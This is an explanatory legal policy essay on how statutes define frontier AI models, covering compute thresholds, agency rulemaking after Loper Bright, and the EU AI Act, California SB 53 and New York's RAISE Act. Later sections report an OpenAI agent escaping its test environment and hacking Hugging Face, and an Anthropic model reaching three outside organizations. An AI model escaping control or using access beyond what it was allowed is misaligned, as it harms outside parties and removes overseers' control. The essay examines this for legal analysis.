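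Defending a threshold as only a filter works better for models above it than for those below it. A harmless model above the threshold leads only to an unnecessary report or agency review, but a dangerous model below it gets no review at all. A legislature that intends its threshold only as a filter should therefore set it low and provide another way to reach dangerous models that fall below it.

The EU's rules come close to this. Their threshold is a tenth of the American one, a company can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The rules will cover many models that are no longer remarkable, and each developer of such a model will have to comply or argue for an exception.

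California and New York set a higher threshold and made it conclusive. Large developers that exceed it must assess their models for catastrophic risks and publish summaries of the results. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under either law, even if its own tests show that the model can help someone build a biological weapon.

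## Who can update a definition, and how quickly?

California and New York wrote their compute thresholds into statute, so only their legislatures can change them. Other laws let an agency revise a definition, and courts sometimes interpret existing wording to cover new technology. Drafters can also link a definition to something that changes, such as an industry standard, so that the definition itself doesn't need to be amended.

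| Route | Typical time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | Months if legislators agree, otherwise indefinite | New York rewrote its definition of a frontier model in about three months; Congress has kept its autodialer definition since 1991 |
| Agency rule | Six months to over four years | The Energy Department took from 2006 to 2010 to set standards for small electric motors |
| Court ruling | Often years after the technology appears | A court first applied the 1988 video privacy law to streaming in 2012 |
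| Self-adjusting definition | No delay once the thing it refers to changes | The federal definition of "drug" follows a reference book that experts revise |

New York amended its act quickly because the governor and legislators had agreed on the changes when she signed the original. In a single day, a court can change how everyone reads a definition, but it has to wait for someone to sue and can only interpret the words in dispute.

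### How an agency changes a rule

Federal agencies normally follow a procedure called notice and comment:

1. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. Companies, advocacy groups and anyone else can send comments.
3. The agency responds to the comments and publishes a final rule.
4. The rule takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later.

A White House office also reviews rules with large economic effects, which typically adds several months. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates of six months to more than four years for the whole process. The Food and Drug Administration puts its average at 3.5 years, and the Department of Transportation's average is 1.5 years. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year, it falls about fivefold in 1.5 years and 47-fold in 3.5 years.

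An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", for example if delay would harm the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security used this exception in October 2023 to waive the 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. In January 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) skipped public comment when it removed a rule on electric vehicles, because a court had ordered the removal and comments could not change the result.

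Shortcuts in rulemaking can take more time than they save. In February 2024 the Energy Department published efficiency standards for stoves as a "direct final rule", without advance notice. Several states sued, and in August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. Congress can make faster updates safer by setting deadlines in the statute, or by letting an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterward.

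### What counts as a small electric motor?

In 1992 Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for small electric motors. Congress defined these as "NEMA general purpose" motors of a certain type, "built in a two-digit frame number series" under a 1987 standard written by the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), a trade group. Frame numbers indicate a motor's physical size but don't directly measure its power.

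The department concluded in 2006 that motors in these frames ranged from 1/4 to 3 horsepower. It published a document on the rule's scope in 2007, a proposal in November 2009 and a final rule in March 2010. NEMA then sued, arguing that the department could not regulate motors above one horsepower, or some weaker ones, as small because NEMA's standard classified them as "medium".

At the time, courts reviewed such disputes under a 1984 precedent, Chevron. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If the statute was ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge thought another reading was better.

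FindLaw's *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* shows how the Fourth Circuit applied this test in 2011. The judges noted that a comma divided the definition in two and that the reference to the 1987 standard came after it, next to the words about frames. In the same act, Congress had also set a horsepower range for larger motors but not for small ones. The statute therefore did not clearly exclude the stronger motors. The department's reading was reasonable because manufacturers' own catalogs advertised motors of up to three horsepower in these frames as "general purpose".

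The court also deliberately left open whether the department could later choose to regulate enclosed motors. The 1987 standard limited general-purpose motors to those with an open casing, but later editions also allowed enclosed ones. Earthjustice, an environmental group, wanted the department to regulate both types, but the department had declined.

### After Loper Bright

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. Judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. Justice Kagan warned in dissent that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding what "rules are going to constrain the development of A.I."

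*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers that warning somewhat overstated, because Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. For example, the federal pesticide law covers any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency "declares to be a pest". The FTC relied on a similar power when it added biometric identifiers to its children's privacy rule in 2025. Courts can still review whether an agency stayed within the authority Congress gave it.

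The law on motors requires the Energy Department to set standards for small electric motors but doesn't expressly authorize it to define them. The department could argue that the power to define is implied, but according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, this argument would be less likely to succeed than the Chevron argument that succeeded in 2011. A court that rejected it would choose the better of the two readings.

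No court appears to have decided the horsepower question again. If one did, the department would have a good chance of winning, because the Fourth Circuit found that several reliable signs of meaning "strongly support" its reading. The change matters more for enclosed motors, which the department could have excluded in 2010 and included later under Chevron, as long as both readings were reasonable. Now a court would look for one best reading, and the department could not switch to another as the market changed. Loper Bright may therefore make it harder for agencies to revise a definition than to defend the first version.

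Courts are settling the meaning of the same energy law slowly, as two later disputes show. In one, the Third Circuit's *Zodiac Pool Systems LLC v. US Department of Energy* (2025), a manufacturer argued that the department had no authority over motors for pool pumps. The judges refused to consider the argument because nobody had raised it during the rulemaking and the company had itself asked for the rule to close a "loophole".

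The second dispute, the D.C. Circuit's *American Gas Association v. DOE* (2025), concerned efficiency rules for furnaces and water heaters. The court heard arguments in November 2024 and upheld the rules 2–1 a year later, as Farah reported in *DC Circuit backs DOE efficiency rules for furnaces, water heaters* (2025). In their *Reply Brief* (2026), the challengers told the Supreme Court that the majority had deferred to the department without saying so, because it invoked the department's "expertise" and declined to "second-guess" it. The government's lawyers then conceded error. In June 2026 the justices set the ruling aside and sent the case back, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (2026). They did not decide what the statute means.

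An agency's interpretation often goes unchallenged. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) observes that courts have almost never tested the Energy Department's readings of this law in nearly five decades, partly because the department's approach to enforcement encourages companies to settle.

### Fax machines and the FCC

Loper Bright left open whether a trial judge in a private lawsuit had to follow an FCC order that nobody had challenged in time. The federal Hobbs Act requires challenges to such orders to be filed directly in an appeals court within 60 days. Several courts had inferred from this that trial judges must treat the orders as binding.

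The Supreme Court rejected that view in June 2025, in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson. A chiropractic practice had sued over unwanted faxes under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine". While the case was pending, the FCC decided that this term did not cover online fax services. The trial judge followed the FCC and rejected the claims involving those services. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the judge should have interpreted the statute independently, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

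The decision makes an agency's update less reliable for everyone. Judges in private suits may well agree with the FCC's rulings that text messages are "calls" and that AI-generated voices are "artificial", but those rulings no longer bind them.

### How much can Congress delegate?

Even an express grant of power can face two constitutional objections. One is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022. It requires an agency to have "clear congressional authorization" to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think that defining frontier AI could count as such a decision in some settings. An agency would be vulnerable if it relied on a general power to protect consumers, but much safer if Congress had told it to define the term.

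The nondelegation doctrine restricts Congress itself, which may not give away its legislative power. A statute satisfies the doctrine if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine in only two cases, both in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter approach in which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would only fill in details. In June 2025, however, six justices applied the existing test in FCC v. Consumers' Research and upheld a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service.

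A federal law could probably let an agency adjust a compute threshold so that it keeps covering the most advanced models. Deciding how much else the agency may change is harder. If Congress authorized it only to revise the number, the agency might be unable to add a test of capabilities when training compute became a poor guide. A broad power to decide which models count as "frontier" would solve that problem, but it would let unelected officials choose whom the law covers. It would also be more vulnerable to legal challenge if the Supreme Court later tightened the nondelegation doctrine.

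### Definitions that adjust themselves

Federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a regularly revised reference work on medicines. When its editors recognize a new substance, the legal definition expands without a vote in Congress. Congress used a related method for toys, making a private body's safety standards mandatory and telling the Consumer Product Safety Commission to adopt future revisions. Agencies have less freedom than Congress. A regulation that incorporates a standard must specify the edition, so a new edition has no legal effect until the agency amends the regulation.

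Congress tied the definition of a small electric motor to the 1987 edition of a NEMA standard. In *Energy Conservation Program* (2026), published that February, the Department of Energy was still using that edition to decide which motors its review covered. If Congress had referred to the current edition, enclosed motors might have entered the definition automatically. But NEMA represents the companies that make the motors, so they could also have reduced their own obligations by revising the standard.

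A definition can also depend on what regulators already know. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires clearance for any "new chemical substance", meaning one not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that a definition of frontier AI could work similarly, with models leaving the category once regulators understood their capabilities and risks. Someone would still have to decide when that had happened. Developers can also change a familiar model by training it further, whereas a chemical's identity is fairly stable.

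The performance test in the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 was also self-adjusting, because it compared new models with those of 2024. Suppose Congress enacted the same test and an agency announced that, for 2027, 10^25 operations would be enough to meet it. Unless the statute expressly let the agency set that figure, a developer could challenge it, and after Loper Bright the court would not have to defer to the agency.

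### The European Commission's power and California's report

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold for models with systemic risk and add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission must act when changes such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" mean that the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which updates details of a law without reopening the whole text. After the Commission consults national experts and adopts the act, the European Parliament and the member governments each have three months to object. They can extend that period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power altogether.

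The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2025, when its guidelines on general-purpose models still used the original figure. The Commission can also designate individual models, which makes amending the threshold less urgent.

California considered giving an agency similar power. The final version of SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have let the Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the minimum cost. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer", according to the California State Assembly. The state's expert working group had recommended thresholds that officials could keep "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", in a draft quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*.

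Legislators removed the attorney general's power before passing SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The act instead requires the California Department of Technology to report each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by January 1, 2027.

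The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* tells the department what to consider:

- comparable thresholds in international standards and federal law
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the result

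These factors favor a compute threshold over a capability test. The act also requires the department to align its recommendations with any federal definition consistent with the act's purposes.

The California Department of Technology invited public input until June 1, 2026 (*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). As of August, the State of California's register of required reports showed nothing filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the department does not appear to have published a draft.

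The department can only recommend changes to SB 53's definition, although Orrick describes the act as "designed to evolve". If legislators accepted the department's first report and passed a bill in 2027, the new definition would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, two years after the act did. New York would still have to amend its own copy of the definition.

Other proposals could overtake the review. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a separate November report that recommends setting mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and letting the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency. If the legislature adopted those standards, they would depend less on the definition of a frontier model, because smaller developers would also have to comply.

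### The drawbacks of easy updates

Companies need to know which rules apply before they commit money to a product. A developer may plan a training run for months, and a regulator that lowered the threshold partway through could impose duties the developer had no reason to expect. Agencies can reduce this problem by delaying when a rule takes effect, as the Energy Department did when it gave motor manufacturers five years to meet its 2010 standards. A delay that long would make little sense for AI models, but even a few months' notice would let a developer prepare.

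Easy updates also reduce legislators' control over the law. Changing a compute threshold can add dozens of companies to the law's scope or remove them, even though it can look like a technical adjustment. The EU deals with this by letting elected bodies block an amendment, which otherwise takes effect. California requires legislators to approve each change, which is slower.

Agencies can use delegated power to narrow a law, as officials did each time they raised the export limit for supercomputers, although supporters of delegation often assume that agencies will use it to keep up with new risks. Under Article 51(3), the EU's threshold could move in either direction, since better algorithms are a reason to lower it and cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise it.

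A change of government can also reverse an agency's direction. Utility Dive reports that the Trump administration withdrew an efficiency rule for electric motors that manufacturers and utilities had supported. The Department of Energy had expected the rule to save businesses up to $56 billion over 30 years of sales. Officials can also narrow a rule in practice without rewriting it. In its *Electric Motors Enforcement Policy* (2026), the department justified continued "enforcement discretion" for some motors partly as a way to preserve stability while it reviewed the rules. California's officials cannot narrow SB 53's definitions by regulation, but the law cannot make them enforce it against every developer it covers.

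## Which definitions suit rules for frontier AI?

How often a definition needs updating depends partly on what it measures. California and New York measure the computation used to train a model. A legislature could instead base its definition on what a model can do, how much harm it could cause, or how well regulators understand it. It could also regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, or write rules that don't mention AI.

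The table compares these strategies on four points: whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, whether anyone can measure what the definition refers to, whether the definition keeps working as training gets cheaper, and who decides doubtful cases.

| What the law tests | Known in advance? | Measurable? | Survives cheaper training? | Who decides doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
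| Compute alone | Yes | Yes, from the developer's records | No | A court, though few cases are doubtful |
| Compute or equivalent capability | Only above the threshold | Partly | Yes, while the tests stay relevant | An agency or a court |
| Capability | Seldom before training | With difficulty | Yes | Whoever chooses the tests |
| Risk | No | Barely | Yes | An agency |
| Novelty | Only with a clear list of known models | Only through a proxy | Partly, because familiar dangers drop out | The agency that keeps the list |
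| The developer's size | Yes, from its accounts | Yes | For the leaders, but not for small followers | An agency or a court |
| Conduct or harm, with no definition of AI | Yes, because the law covers everyone | No need to measure the model | Yes | A court, usually after the harm |

### Computation, alone or with a capability test

A developer can easily apply a compute threshold to its own models, but outsiders struggle to check the result. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, lists only three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The list relies on Epoch AI's public estimates, so it probably misses some models. A regulator would need company records to find them.

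Compute is also only part of California's definition, which refers to a "broad data set" and "generality of output". Miranda Bogen, who wrote the entry on SB 53 in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, thinks these terms are under-defined and expects disputes over them. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model only on genetic and protein data. It could argue that the data set isn't broad, even though the model might be better than any chatbot at designing a pathogen.

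*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests the number of parameters and the size of the dataset as backup measures. They would help little as training comes to require less computation, because using less computation normally means using fewer parameters or less data too.

For this reason, the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 added a test of equivalent performance, which covered a model trained with computing power "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected" to match a 2024 model above the threshold. But a distilled model gets much of its ability from a larger model's answers, so its developer could argue that the amount of computing power gave no reason to expect such performance.

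The EU leaves these cases to the European Commission. According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model has reached the threshold, and can then contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate smaller models, including distilled ones, however the developer made them. But a company whose model is below the threshold can't be sure what the Commission will decide. That uncertainty is easier to accept if the company's duties begin only after the decision.

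### Capability and risk

President Biden's 2023 order paired its compute threshold with a broader definition based on dangerous abilities. The order's examples of these abilities were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Ignoring safeguards makes sense for models that anyone can download, because users can remove them.

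A definition based on a model's capabilities describes what governments worry about. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Mythos model. According to CSIS, the model's reported ability to find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems led the White House to consider government review of such models before release. The model's training compute had little to do with that reaction.

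But a capability test is a poor basis for rules about training, because a developer can seldom apply it until training is over. Researchers also find it hard to design benchmarks for models that can do many different things. And a definition that depends on test results gives developers a reason not to run the tests. A legislature could require tests from every developer above a modest compute threshold, but the rule would then still rely on compute to determine who must test.

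A definition based on risk would let a legislature exclude a very capable model that demonstrably can't do much harm. However, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes risk as even harder to measure than capability. The approach is also circular, because the main purpose of a frontier law is to make developers find out how risky their models are, and a developer would have to finish that work to learn whether the law required it.

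State legislatures have avoided the circularity by addressing risk in developers' duties. SB 53 identifies models by compute and requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, roughly those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The EU adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. A legislature can change the list of risks without changing which models the law covers.

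### New chemicals and new models

Frontier models worry legislators partly because nobody can predict everything the models will be able to do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls definitions that target this uncertainty "epistemic" because they depend on what regulators know. It compares them mainly to U.S. law on new chemicals.

The Environmental Protection Agency started its list of existing chemicals in the 1970s with about 62,000 substances. A company that wants to make a substance not on the list must normally notify the agency at least 90 days in advance. Since 2016 the agency has had to reach a decision on each new substance before production begins. A company can usually tell whether its substance is new by checking the list.

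Deciding when an AI model is new is much harder, because a developer may save hundreds of versions of a model during training, each with slightly different parameters. If every version counted as new, the agency would receive more applications than it could handle. The law would need a measure of similarity, such as test scores or training compute, and would have that measure's weaknesses.

Being familiar doesn't make something safe, either. The original list recorded only what companies were already making, and it included asbestos. The agency tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later. Likewise, a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is just as dangerous if regulators have already seen another model that can.

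Novelty may work better as a condition of a single duty. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluation of the most powerful models. According to CSIS, a developer can skip the evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe. A mistake about similarity could then mean a missed evaluation, but the developer's other duties would still apply.

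### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier laws should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. A good reason to do so is that the company as a whole makes many important safety decisions, such as how to protect its models from theft and which employees can use an unreleased one. A law that covers the company also avoids the need to reclassify each model whenever engineers train it further.

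Other laws already base duties on both size and type of product. The EU's Digital Services Act places heavier duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. SB 53 uses revenue to separate large developers from small ones, but only among developers of frontier models, which it identifies by compute.

CSIS reports that a pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computation for a model and more than $100 million for all their models over the previous 12 months. Counting spending across all models makes it harder for a developer to avoid coverage by pointing to one cheap training run. The final run for DeepSeek's R1 reportedly cost about $6 million, but hundreds of experiments came before it.

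The main objection to such tests, which Bogen describes, is that a small organization may build a model with a high risk of harm. Cheaper training makes this more likely. A company could also divide its work among subsidiaries, so the law would have to add up spending across affiliates. Large companies with harmless models would have some unnecessary paperwork, but they can handle it more easily than a startup can.

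### Laws that don't define AI

In the closing chapter of the handbook by Adams and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that legislators sometimes do better not to define AI, or even mention it. Discrimination, unsafe products and invasions of privacy existed long before modern AI, so a law can prohibit them whatever tool someone uses. He regards the constant difficulty of defining AI as a sign that it isn't a stable category.

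Garcia also warns that laws can favor whatever technology legislators understood when they wrote them. Early American telecommunications law was written for calls that each had their own circuit, so networks that send data in packets were hard to classify. Internet copyright law relied on a central company to remove infringing files when notified. Large platforms could do this, but networks in which users exchange files directly had no central company to do it.

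A lawsuit over an AI agent shows how a law that doesn't define AI can still apply to it. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The court won't have to decide whether the agent was a frontier model, but it may have to decide whose knowledge or intent matters when software chooses the target.

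Product liability law raises a similar problem. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), legal researcher Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that a manufacturer in the EU can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether it is enough for an AI company to say it didn't want an incident, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent one.

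Garcia's approach suits prohibitions and liability, which can apply to everyone, better than it suits duties to act before a catastrophe happens. A frontier law requires certain companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. A legislature can't sensibly require that of everyone who writes software, so it needs some way to choose the companies, even if it never uses the term "AI".

### Five systems under four tests

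The differences between the strategies are easier to see with examples:

- **Reinforcement learning:** a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations of pretraining, the main training run, and 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning
- **Distillation:** a model trained on a frontier model's answers with 2 × 10^25 operations
- **Internal research model:** a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations that only the company's own staff use
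- **Team of agents:** a program that divides work among twenty different models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 operations
- **Fine-tuned open model:** a downloadable model that took 2 × 10^26 operations, which a small firm trains further with 10^23

All the models are general-purpose, and the companies offer all of them in the EU except the internal one. The developer test is a simplified version of Michigan's and covers any company that spent more than $100 million on computation for its models in the past year.

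| System | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU rules | Developer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Covered | Covered | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Covered if total spending is high enough |
| Distillation | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Depends on who trained it |
| Internal research model | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Covered if total spending is high enough |
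| Team of agents | Not covered | Not covered | No presumption, but the Commission could designate a model | Depends on who built it |
| Fine-tuned open model | Model qualifies, but the firm probably has no duties | Same as SB 53 | Firm isn't responsible as the model's provider | Firm not covered |

Reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the model exceeds the American threshold only because both state laws count later training. A test based on spending could produce a different result. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and the price halves every two years, the whole run costs about $55 million in 2026. A company that trained nothing else would not meet the developer test.

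**Distillation.** At the same prices, the distilled model's computation costs about $10 million, so the original RAISE Act would have covered it. CSIS thinks New York's legislators probably dropped the provision because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. That is a good reason not to name one technique in a statute, but the legislature didn't replace the provision with a broader one.

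**Team of agents.** Training the twenty models took 1.2 × 10^26 operations altogether. Each model is large enough to fall under the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation, but is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below the American threshold. Sun and colleagues propose defining a "model" as trained parameters and their architecture, and a "system" as a model plus other components, such as an interface. By those definitions, the team is one system containing twenty models, but the compute thresholds all refer to models. Bogen warns that SB 53 may miss groups of small models that are more capable together. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, says that agents fit neatly into neither the EU's high-risk category nor its general-purpose one.

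Companies have already used this kind of separation in their defense. According to Sun and colleagues, when regulators accused the face recognition company Clearview AI of violating privacy rights, it replied that its algorithm and its database of faces were separate components. A legislature could apply the threshold to the total training compute of all the models in a system, but then an ordinary business that connected its software to three large commercial models might exceed it without training anything.

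**Fine-tuned open model.** The firm would become a provider in the EU if it used a third of the original model's compute, but its 10^23 operations are hundreds of times less than that. Yet a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards. None of the four tests gives the firm the duties of a frontier developer, and the developer test wouldn't cover it even if it made the model much more dangerous. A prohibition on knowingly distributing a model for use in weapons could apply to the firm, whatever its size.

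### When do a company's duties begin?

The verbs in a law can matter as much as its definitions, as they did when the Illinois biometric act did not cover face templates on Samsung phones. Under California's SB 53, a person becomes a "frontier developer" by training a frontier model or starting to train one. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that SB 53 also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from "internal use" of their models. The EU's AI Act works more like a product safety law, since its duties mostly depend on whether a company has placed a model on the market or put a system into service.

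This difference became important after the Hugging Face break-in and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. The European Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the act covers models that escape during testing.

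The act excludes research in three places. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

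Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", Bot Mutiny reports. He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service just because the agent escaped. A Commission official replied anonymously that the Commission wouldn't enforce the act during testing, but could once an escaped model affected the EU market, as one did at Hugging Face.

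The official's position makes sense as policy but fits the text badly. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and a developer doesn't supply a model to a company by letting it break into that company's servers. Article 2(8) withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that the test became real-world testing when it reached Hugging Face. But the act describes such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that description.

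The Commission has a better argument about models that a company later releases. It told Soares that duties for the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. Once a model is on the market, regulators could therefore ask how its provider assessed the risks of testing it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

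That argument doesn't easily extend to a model that never leaves the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the act. It cites the Hugging Face incident, in which an internal-only research model had the "broadest confirmed role", according to OpenAI's technical report.

Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes one way the EU AI Act could cover AI used only inside a company. The act could treat the company as putting a system into service when it makes the system available for its own use in the EU. Apollo Research also relies on recital 97, which treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market. The recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should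 always have to meet the relevant duties. That addition supports the Commission's position. However, a recital can't override the articles, and a model used only at an office in San Francisco may not count as used in the EU. Pistillo calls the whole matter an open question.

The meaning of the exemption remains unsettled. On December 6, 2026, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. An investigation would settle the question only if it led to a decision that a company challenged in court.

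Chemicals law is a better model for a research exemption. American companies can make a new chemical for research without the usual notice, but only in small quantities. The EU's exemption for AI research has no comparable limit, so it can cover the largest models as well as a student's experiment. A legislature could limit the exemption to models below a compute threshold, or end it when a developer connects a model to the internet.

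### A federal definition for the United States

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models. By August 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with such laws, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates OpenAI's plan to June 2, the same week as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Anthropic's earlier framework, which CSIS examined, would apply only to the largest systems and developers, so its scope depends on both the model and the company.

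The executive branch has largely managed without a general definition. A White House order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which participating companies give the government access to models before release. On June 12 the government blocked non-U.S. citizens from using two named models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. A rule that names models is the simplest kind of closed list. Its coverage is clear, but the government has to act again when a developer releases a new model. ARI also complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria", which leaves developers unable to tell in advance whether they will be affected.

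CSIS argues for a single national framework, mainly so that companies would no longer have to comply with a different law in each state. Definitions add little to that problem so far, since New York copied California's wording and a Massachusetts bill takes the same approach. The states differ more in what they require. For instance, Illinois's new law requires developers to hire outside evaluators, while California only requires them to disclose whether they used any. A national definition would therefore do more to prevent future differences, such as Michigan's spending test, than to remove existing ones.

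Replacing state laws with one national definition would also end useful experimentation by the states. CSIS describes the states as test beds, and their bills have already included performance tests, cost floors and special rules for distilled models. If Congress then neglected the national definition, as it neglected the definition of an autodialer, no state could fill the gap.

Congress could reduce that danger by combining several of the strategies. It could use total spending to identify the main developers, and compute to decide which of their models need a detailed assessment before release. An agency could designate a smaller developer after showing that its model had a dangerous capability, and the developer could appeal to a court. The statute would have to grant the agency that power expressly, along with the power to revise the spending and compute thresholds. A smaller developer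 still couldn't be certain in advance whether it would be designated, but it would have no frontier duties until the agency had made its case.
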